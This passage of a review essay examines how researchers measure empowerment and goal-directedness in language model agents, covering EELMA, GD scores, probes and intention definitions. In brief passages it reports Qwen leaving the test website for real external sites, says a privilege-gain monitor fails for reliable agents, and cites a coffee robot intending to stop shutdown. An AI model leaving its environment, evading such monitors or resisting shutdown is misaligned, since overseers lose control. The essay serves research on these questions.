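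A website has far too many states and actions for this. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate effective empowerment from records of what agents did. They presented their method, EELMA, at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their definition is

effective empowerment = average over visited states of I(aₜ; s* | sₜ),

where aₜ is a single action and s* is the state a random number of steps later. The chance of looking k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 the average is nine steps.

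The method uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell true pairs from false ones.

1. Take an observation, the action that followed and a later observation from the same run, all as text.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of 32 numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state can get similar numbers.
3. Train a network to pick out the true later observation from a batch of 256, given the first observation and the action. Train it to do the same given only the first observation.
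4. Subtract the second score from the first and average the differences.

If training goes perfectly, the first score approaches log [P(o*|o,a)/P(o*)] and the second approaches log [P(o*|o)/P(o*)], where o is the first observation, a is the action, and o* is the later observation. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(o*), which would be very hard to estimate for web pages. The difference measures how much more likely the later observation becomes once the action is known.

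Each score also contains an unknown offset that disappears only with perfect training and an unlimited number of false alternatives. Otherwise, the offsets need not cancel. Each training objective is a lower bound on the information it measures, but subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and can even be negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

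### Why a competent agent doesn't score zero

An agent with one goal and a perfectly reliable policy would score zero, like the hard-wired mouse. Song and colleagues give their agents many different goals and leave the goals out of the estimator's data, so an agent that always takes the same action for a given goal still appears to vary its actions.

Suppose an experimenter tells the mouse which way to go before each run, left in half the runs and right in the other half, and the mouse always obeys. Someone who doesn't know the instructions would measure 0.19 bits of information between its choice and its position, the maximum possible on the ice. The coin-tosser also scores 0.19 bits, so measuring a single step can't distinguish obedience from chance.

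Over longer journeys, a mouse's first step can carry more information about its later position if it has a goal than if it moves at random. In the dry corridor, suppose the mouse's goal is either the square five steps to the left or the one five steps to the right, and it walks straight there and stays. Its first step shows which goal it is heading for, so that step carries 1 bit of information about its position after ten steps. If the mouse tosses a coin before every step, its first step carries only 0.08 bits.

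The purposeful mouse scores higher because its hidden goal is a common cause of its first step and all the later ones, not because its first step has a larger effect. The wind was likewise a common cause of the mouse's choice and its position. If an experimenter forced the first step in the wrong direction, the purposeful mouse would turn round and still reach its goal within ten steps. The information flow from its first step to its final position, which measures causal influence, is therefore zero, compared with 0.08 bits for the aimless, coin-tossing mouse.

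EELMA's estimate thus partly reflects how much an action reveals about where the agent is heading. Once the purposeful mouse has left the starting square, its position already reveals the goal, so its remaining steps score zero.

Song and colleagues use a theorem adapted from Vivek Myers and colleagues to justify treating the measure as a sign of general ability. Under certain assumptions, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward over many goals, where the reward includes a bonus for randomness. The proof uses the information that actions carry about the goal. It assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it favours better actions according to the same exponential rule that MEG uses. Realistic tasks do not spread rewards uniformly, since users do not ask an assistant to reach arbitrary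 web pages.

### Checks in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two toy environments, where they could calculate effective empowerment directly by counting transitions. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing boxes. In one version, it could push some of the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods. The researchers collected 800 runs with random goals.

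EELMA ranked the states of each game much as direct counting did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. It gave low scores to an agent shut in by boxes and higher scores to one that could push them aside. In the Tower of Hanoi, it gave higher scores to arrangements with the disks spread out, where more moves are possible. These correlations compare states within a game, so they do not test whether EELMA ranks different agents correctly, although Song and colleagues later use it to compare agents.

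They also had a language model rewrite the descriptions of each state in varied English. Here are the resulting averages, in bits:

| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original states | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |

Counting fails when the wording varies because it treats every new sentence as a new state. EELMA handles varied wording well in Gridworld but underestimates the true empowerment by more than 90% in the Tower of Hanoi. Song and colleagues also report a root-mean-square error of only 0.127 bits for EELMA on the reworded Tower of Hanoi. That is hard to reconcile with an average estimate 0.27 bits below the true average, unless the two figures come from different runs or weight the states differently. The discrepancy matters because web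 pages vary at least as much as the reworded text, and there are no true values to check the web estimates against.

Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly worked much worse. Given the definition and a summary of the transitions, Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25.

Changes that helped agents in the games usually also raised their estimated effective empowerment. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its previous three steps raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. As the researchers added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the channel capacity, and rewards also fell.

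### Web browsing

WebArena is a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out realistic tasks, such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on a code-hosting site (GitLab), a copy of the forum Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. Their empowerment estimates concern what later happened on the websites, whereas the KL figures for language models cover only the text that a model writes.

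Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which is lower when a task takes more steps. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains and no clear relationship in the fourth, the shop. The table lists their results for the three OpenAI models, first effective empowerment in bits and then reward.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 | Correlation |
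|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42, 0.032 | 0.51, 0.063 | 0.38, 0.035 | 0.94 |
| Reddit | 0.42, 0.015 | 0.71, 0.054 | 0.39, 0.032 | 0.86 |
| Shop administration | 0.36, 0.046 | 0.46, 0.069 | 0.36, 0.060 | 0.83 |
| Shop | 0.50, 0.070 | 0.69, 0.066 | 0.55, 0.059 | −0.11 |

The last column gives ordinary correlations calculated from these figures, and the first three match the published range. Song and colleagues describe theirs as rank correlations across four models, but with four models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be a multiple of 0.2. The published range therefore seems to come from three points per domain, without Qwen. Three unrelated points would produce a correlation of at least 0.83 about one time in five, and at least 0.94 about one time in nine.

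The result also depends on the penalty for slowness. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, although GPT-4o had much higher effective empowerment. If plain success rates replace discounted rewards, the correlations in the first three domains fall to 0.84, 0.19 and 0.29. Some of the differences between models are smaller than the noise in the estimator. Retraining the estimator on the same runs produced scores from 0.37 to 0.47 bits for GPT-4o-mini on Reddit, while the averages for GPT-4o-mini and o3 differed by only 0.03 bits.

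Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward is 0.39. If the 16 points were independent, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance roughly one time in seven, but they are not independent. Three simpler measures, the variety of states visited, the variety of actions and the length of the run, had weaker correlations with reward, between −0.12 and 0.16.

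Song and colleagues suggest that agents could move around the shop's site easily but struggled to reason about prices. More influence over which pages they saw would not have helped them with that reasoning.

The models were also old when the paper appeared. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024 and o3 from 2025. The three OpenAI models completed only 5% to 17% of their tasks in each domain. Nobody seems to have published EELMA estimates for the far more capable agents of late 2026.

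### Customer service

In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On 50 airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. With only three models, the rankings by empowerment and reward would match by chance one time in six even if the two were unrelated.

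On 115 retail tasks the relationship was reversed, and the smaller models had higher effective empowerment. All three models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls, each of which produced a different error message, so their actions carried a lot of information to the next state without helping the customer.

Across both domains, the rank correlation is 0.71, based on six points. Pooling the domains mixes differences between models with differences between domains, and Song and colleagues call the figure descriptive. The variety of states visited had a correlation of −0.71, because stronger models made fewer distinct tool calls.

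### Logging in

Song and colleagues also used EELMA to look for individual actions that give an agent much more control. They changed the shop's administration pages so that the agent was no longer logged in automatically and had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

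The score for a single action is the KL divergence between the distribution of futures that follow it and the distribution that follows the agent's usual mix of actions in the same state. It measures optimization in bits, with the agent's own average behaviour as the baseline. When scores were averaged within each run first, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits. Since the true value can't be negative, the estimate for invalid entries is too low by at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the score for valid ones.

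The difference was clear for passwords, at 0.154 bits versus −0.112 bits. For usernames it was not statistically significant, partly because the agent entered only 22 invalid ones. Logging in earned no reward, so EELMA identified the important step without anyone labelling it. Song and colleagues suggest monitoring agents this way to detect when they gain access or privileges.

Such a monitor would work worse for more reliable agents. If an agent makes a valid entry with probability q in some state, the entry's true score can't exceed log₂(1/q), which is 1 bit when q is 0.5 and 0.014 bits when q is 0.99. An agent that always logged in would score zero, however much access it gained. Comparing its future with that of an agent prevented from logging in would avoid this problem but require an intervention.

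### Influence without a target

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks, yet its effective empowerment was about as high as GPT-4o-mini's and o3's. In 43 of 106 runs it left the copy of Reddit and went to outside websites, most often the real Reddit. These visits led to many different pages and raised its empowerment score.

The wandering and the invalid tool calls both involved real influence. Qwen's choice of address determined which page it saw, and an invalid call determined which error message came back. A more accurate estimator would still count both. These cases are failures of effective empowerment only if someone uses it to measure ability or steering, and optimization at a distance requires steering towards particular outcomes.

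Song and colleagues acknowledge that more options are not always better, since one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. They also note that their measure misses some forms of influence, such as an agent's indirect effect on what people believe and decide.

One could look for steering by putting the goals back into the data and measuring how much information they carry to the later states. On the ice, the instructions carry 0.19 bits to the obedient mouse's position and none to the coin-tosser's. Qwen's habit of wandering to the same outside pages whatever its task would add nothing to this measure. Song and colleagues chose the goals, so they could calculate it, but they do not report it. The measure would still not show whether an agent followed its instructions, because a mouse that always went the opposite way would also score 0.19 bits.

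## Goal-directedness tests on language models, and whether they estimate these definitions

EELMA measures how much influence an agent's actions have, regardless of the agent's goal. Other studies give a language model a goal and check whether the model pursues it. Several of these studies cite MEG or the agent-discovery test but calculate something else, and working out how close their measures are to the ones they cite takes some algebra.

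### How much of its ability a model uses

Shimi had objected to Wentworth's proposal that an incompetent agent can fail so badly that it looks like no agent at all. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing what a model achieves with the most it could achieve given its abilities. If R is the total reward in a task, the goal-directedness of a policy π with capabilities c is

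GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀]).

The policy π₀ acts at random, and the maximum is over all policies π′ with the same capabilities c. A model that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's capabilities.

On a dry floor, the mouse goes to visible cheese in 80% of runs, while random moves would succeed half the time. If it has perfect eyesight, it could succeed every time, so its GD is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If its eyesight is so poor that it can't do better than 80%, its GD is 1. Its MEG is 0.28 bits in both cases, because MEG doesn't depend on eyesight. The two measures also differ for a sharp-eyed mouse that always runs away from cheese, which has a GD of −1 and a MEG of 1 bit.

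The formula divides a gain in expected utility by a scale, as does the one that the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* derived from its six conditions. Here the scale is the largest gain an agent of the same ability could make.

The four tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall:

- **Information Gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure any block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%.
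- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and Execute:** do the same, but also build the towers move by move. Each move has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined Task:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

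To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers test each skill separately. For Information Gathering, the calculation has four steps.

1. Ask the model to find the height of a single block, and record its errors over many attempts.
2. Take the blocks from a real run of the full task, and add one of these errors to each height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the true height of their tower.
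4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 16 cm tall on average. If the simulated towers average 17.8 cm and the model's real towers average 17.2 cm, its GD is (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.67.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 for goal-directedness on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their scores on Information Gathering and the Combined Task were not clearly below it.

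The models often lost points because they took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did worse than its abilities allowed.

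The scores differ from success rates. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, which lowered its score. Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on Plan and Execute but scored very high, because it made about as many when tested on each skill alone.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is also careless when measuring a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its GD will be too high. A low score could also have a cause other than weak goal-directedness, such as training that rewards short answers. The researchers did check whether long conversations caused the low scores, by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks in one conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length does not fully explain the low scores.

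### A grid with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues also start from success at a given task, but they change the environment and look inside the model. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids and chose optimal moves from 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Reflecting, rotating, or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, had no statistically significant effect on performance.

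The prompt shows the agent the whole grid before every move, so swapping the start and the goal is more like changing what the agent observes than like a mechanism intervention, though it resembles one, such as moving the cheese. One fixed rule from grids to moves could produce all these results. The mouse that sees the cheese and goes to it follows such a rule. Arghal and colleagues also didn't change what the moves do, for example by making "up" move the agent down, which would be the equivalent of reversing the ice.

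Another experiment is closer to the agent-discovery test. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. An agent that fetched the key only to open the door should now ignore it, but this agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

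Taken literally, Kenton and colleagues' test for a terminal edge would classify the key as something the agent wanted for its own sake. But about half of all random moves would also bring the agent closer to the key, and it could sometimes have picked up the key on its way to the goal. A proper test would move the useless key around an otherwise identical grid and see whether the agent's route changed. Arghal and colleagues came close to this by using grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the agent collected the key in 67% of runs.

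Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these mistakes must be optimal on the reconstruction by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two are optimal. The real grid also explained the agent's moves better overall, since 87% of them were optimal on it and 83% on the reconstruction.

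Another probe predicted the agent's next move with 66% accuracy after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before and 25% for guessing. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers copied activity from one run into another, the agent's choices changed only if every layer was copied at once.

### Values fitted to an agent's moves

A follow-up from some of the same researchers comes closer to MEG. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, recorded 3,194 moves by GPT-OSS-20B in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They looked for values g that would explain these moves, assuming that the agent chooses move a in state s with probability

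p(a | s) = exp(g(s′)) / Σ exp(g(s″)),

where s′ is the state that the move leads to and the sum is over the states that the four possible moves lead to.

MEG makes predictions of the same form. The values g need not be a utility function, because a square can be valuable for what it leads to. But one can turn them into a utility function by setting

U(s′) = g(s′) − log Σ exp(g(s″)),

where the sum is now over the states that the agent could reach from s′. On the last move, U is simply g. Putting this utility into soft value iteration with β = 1 gives back g as the value of each move. A search for the values that best predict the moves is therefore also a search for a utility function over the task's states with a high MEG.

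Okcu and colleagues do not present their method this way, and they report accuracy instead of the average log probability that MEG requires. In states left out of the fitting, the values predicted 45.2% of the moves that the agent made after reasoning. If a predictor gave its first choice a probability of 45.2% every time and divided the rest equally among the other moves, this accuracy would correspond to 0.14 bits per move, out of a possible 2.

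The true MEG could be much higher, because the fitted values had to be a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, which rules out many utility functions. The agent preferred an optimal move at 76.7% of the points checked during reasoning, so assuming that it was heading for the goal might have predicted its moves better than the fitted values did. In a separate experiment with four rooms, the same method reached 96.0% accuracy when fitted to optimal moves, but only 45.4% when fitted to the agent's own moves. The activations could therefore support a good account of how to reach the goal, but not of what the agent did.

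The gap in the title is the agent's regret, calculated from the fitted values and the state that probes decode from its activations. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned.

### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention within a causal model. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

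The formal version also allows for chance. A setting fixes every chance event in a run. The agent follows policy π, and π̂ is an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes Y in the settings w if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in w at the values it would have under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough.

For the mouse on ice, going right gets the cheese in 70% of runs and going left in 30%. In 67.5% of runs, the mouse would not slip and the cheese is on the right. If someone guaranteed the cheese in just these runs, going left would succeed 97.5% of the time, and the mouse would no longer have a reason to go right. It therefore intends to get the cheese in these runs. In another 2.5% of runs, the mouse slips to the left and happens to find the cheese there. Guaranteeing the cheese in those runs would raise the success rate of going left only to 32.5%, so the mouse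 does not intend to get the cheese in them.

The same calculation shows that the learner intends to end up on the right, though only as a means of getting the cheese. The definition therefore covers means as well as ends, unlike a terminal edge, which identifies only ends. Ward and colleagues want to include means because a robot that fetches coffee might also intend to stop people switching it off.

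Because an AI system's beliefs and utility function are hard to inspect, they add a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. The learner passes this test and the hard-wired mouse fails. The two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally and changes its policy only when that makes it strictly better off, much as Kenton and colleagues assume.

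Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to published results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent continued to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, went for the coin wherever it was. The first agent is like the hard-wired mouse, though it learned its behaviour, and the second is like the mouse that sees the cheese. Neither agent kept learning in the new levels, so the experiments test how fixed policies behave there.

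Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. They also told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting at the word once the user said it, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

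A third case is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. According to the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might not have recognized the instructions at first, or that the extra sentence might have changed how it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. A useful control would mention C-4 without claiming that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4 would be enough to explain the refusal.

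These are demonstrations, with one exchange per prompt version and no scores. A measurement would need many samples of each version and a rule for deciding when two answers differ enough to count as different policies.

### Looser uses of the term

The likelihood ratio that Xu and Rivera proposed in 2024 is 1 for the mouse on ice, so it is uninformative there. A random reward favours right as often as left, so optimizing one is no more likely to produce either fixed choice than picking a policy at random. In their random decision processes, the best clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state, which optimal policies tended to avoid.

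For LLaMA-2-7B, a classifier was trained on the activations of models fine-tuned on one set of mathematics problems and tested on models fine-tuned on another. It correctly ranked models trained on one token per text, ten tokens and all tokens. This shows that a classifier can detect how a model was trained, but the experiment didn't test whether the model pursued anything as a result.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) uses the term even more loosely. It counts how often models mention the final objective in their plans while playing the board game Risk. Gemini did so in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Overall, models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But most of the turns with a mention were probably Gemini's, so the difference could just mean that Gemini played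 better. A model can also pursue an objective without mentioning it.

### The argument that goal-directedness depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard extend their doubts about MEG to every attempt to measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that agents respond to one another. If two mice are watching each other and one walks away from the cheese, it could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer needs a model of that mouse's beliefs, including its beliefs about the other mouse. The calculation soon becomes intractable, and the usual ways of simplifying it assume much of the answer.

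Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside a system has its own problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal states, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. They cite research on mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal.

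To support the argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting agents into realistic simulations with other agents and observing what they do over time, instead of measuring goals. Researchers could look for persistence or sensitivity to norms without assuming that anything inside the agents corresponds to a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that simulations will go out of date as the way people use AI agents keeps changing. Researchers would also still have to decide what counts as persistence, and towards what, so the results would still depend partly on the observer.

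### What the measurements can answer

The experiment on raw weights is weak evidence against probes in general. Reordering a network's hidden units usually doesn't change its behavior, so networks that behave identically can have very different lists of weights. Probing a model's activations is more promising.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with two to four steps. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose outputs carry information about the next step. From these outputs, they could produce a correct description of the step in over 90% of cases, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out at least a substantial part of the same step in C++, using different code,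 in up to 96% of cases.

This result comes from an intervention, so it shows more than a correlation picked out by an observer. It also counts against part of the argument about different internal states, since one internal pattern led to the same operation in two languages. But it concerns a single model and steps that the prompt spelled out. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still do most of the steps, so the information evidently travels by other routes as well. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

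Changing the environment can also settle some disputes about how finely to describe a goal. During the first CoinRun agent's training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" described the same behaviour, but moving the coin made them predict different behaviour. An experimenter can test two descriptions wherever their predictions differ, and if they never differ, choosing between them doesn't change what anyone should expect. No finite set of experiments can distinguish every pair of descriptions, so a score is always relative to the alternatives that someone thought to compare.

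The block-stacking study also provides some evidence that the scores reflect more than the researchers' choice of framework. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on two other tests, which measured how often a model rebuilt a fallen tower and how many times it measured a block. But every test used blocks and several shared a subtask, so agreement across a much wider range of tasks would be more convincing.

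Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating these measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the tools only where they fit.

### What each number estimates

| Study | What it reports | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | Share of the achievable gain that a model obtains | A related quantity: a scaled gain in expected utility, not MEG or bits of optimization |
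| Arghal and colleagues | Accuracy of moves and of probes | A task score, with one experiment that resembles part of the agent-discovery test |
| Okcu and colleagues | Accuracy of fitted values, and regret | A related quantity, one step short of a lower bound on MEG for an unknown utility |
| Ward and colleagues | Whether single responses change | A demonstration of a definition close to agent discovery, without an estimate |
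| Xu and Rivera | Output of a classifier | An estimate of their own ratio in toy environments, and a test for the type of training in a language model |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Success at reading and transplanting the next step | Evidence about internal representations, which none of the definitions requires |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* | Frequency of goal language | A word count |

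With little extra work, Okcu and colleagues could get an approximate lower bound on the MEG of a trained language model, in a grid with 142 possible states. They already fit their values by maximizing the log probability of the agent's moves, so they would only need to report the average of this log probability for the states they left out and subtract the score for random guessing.
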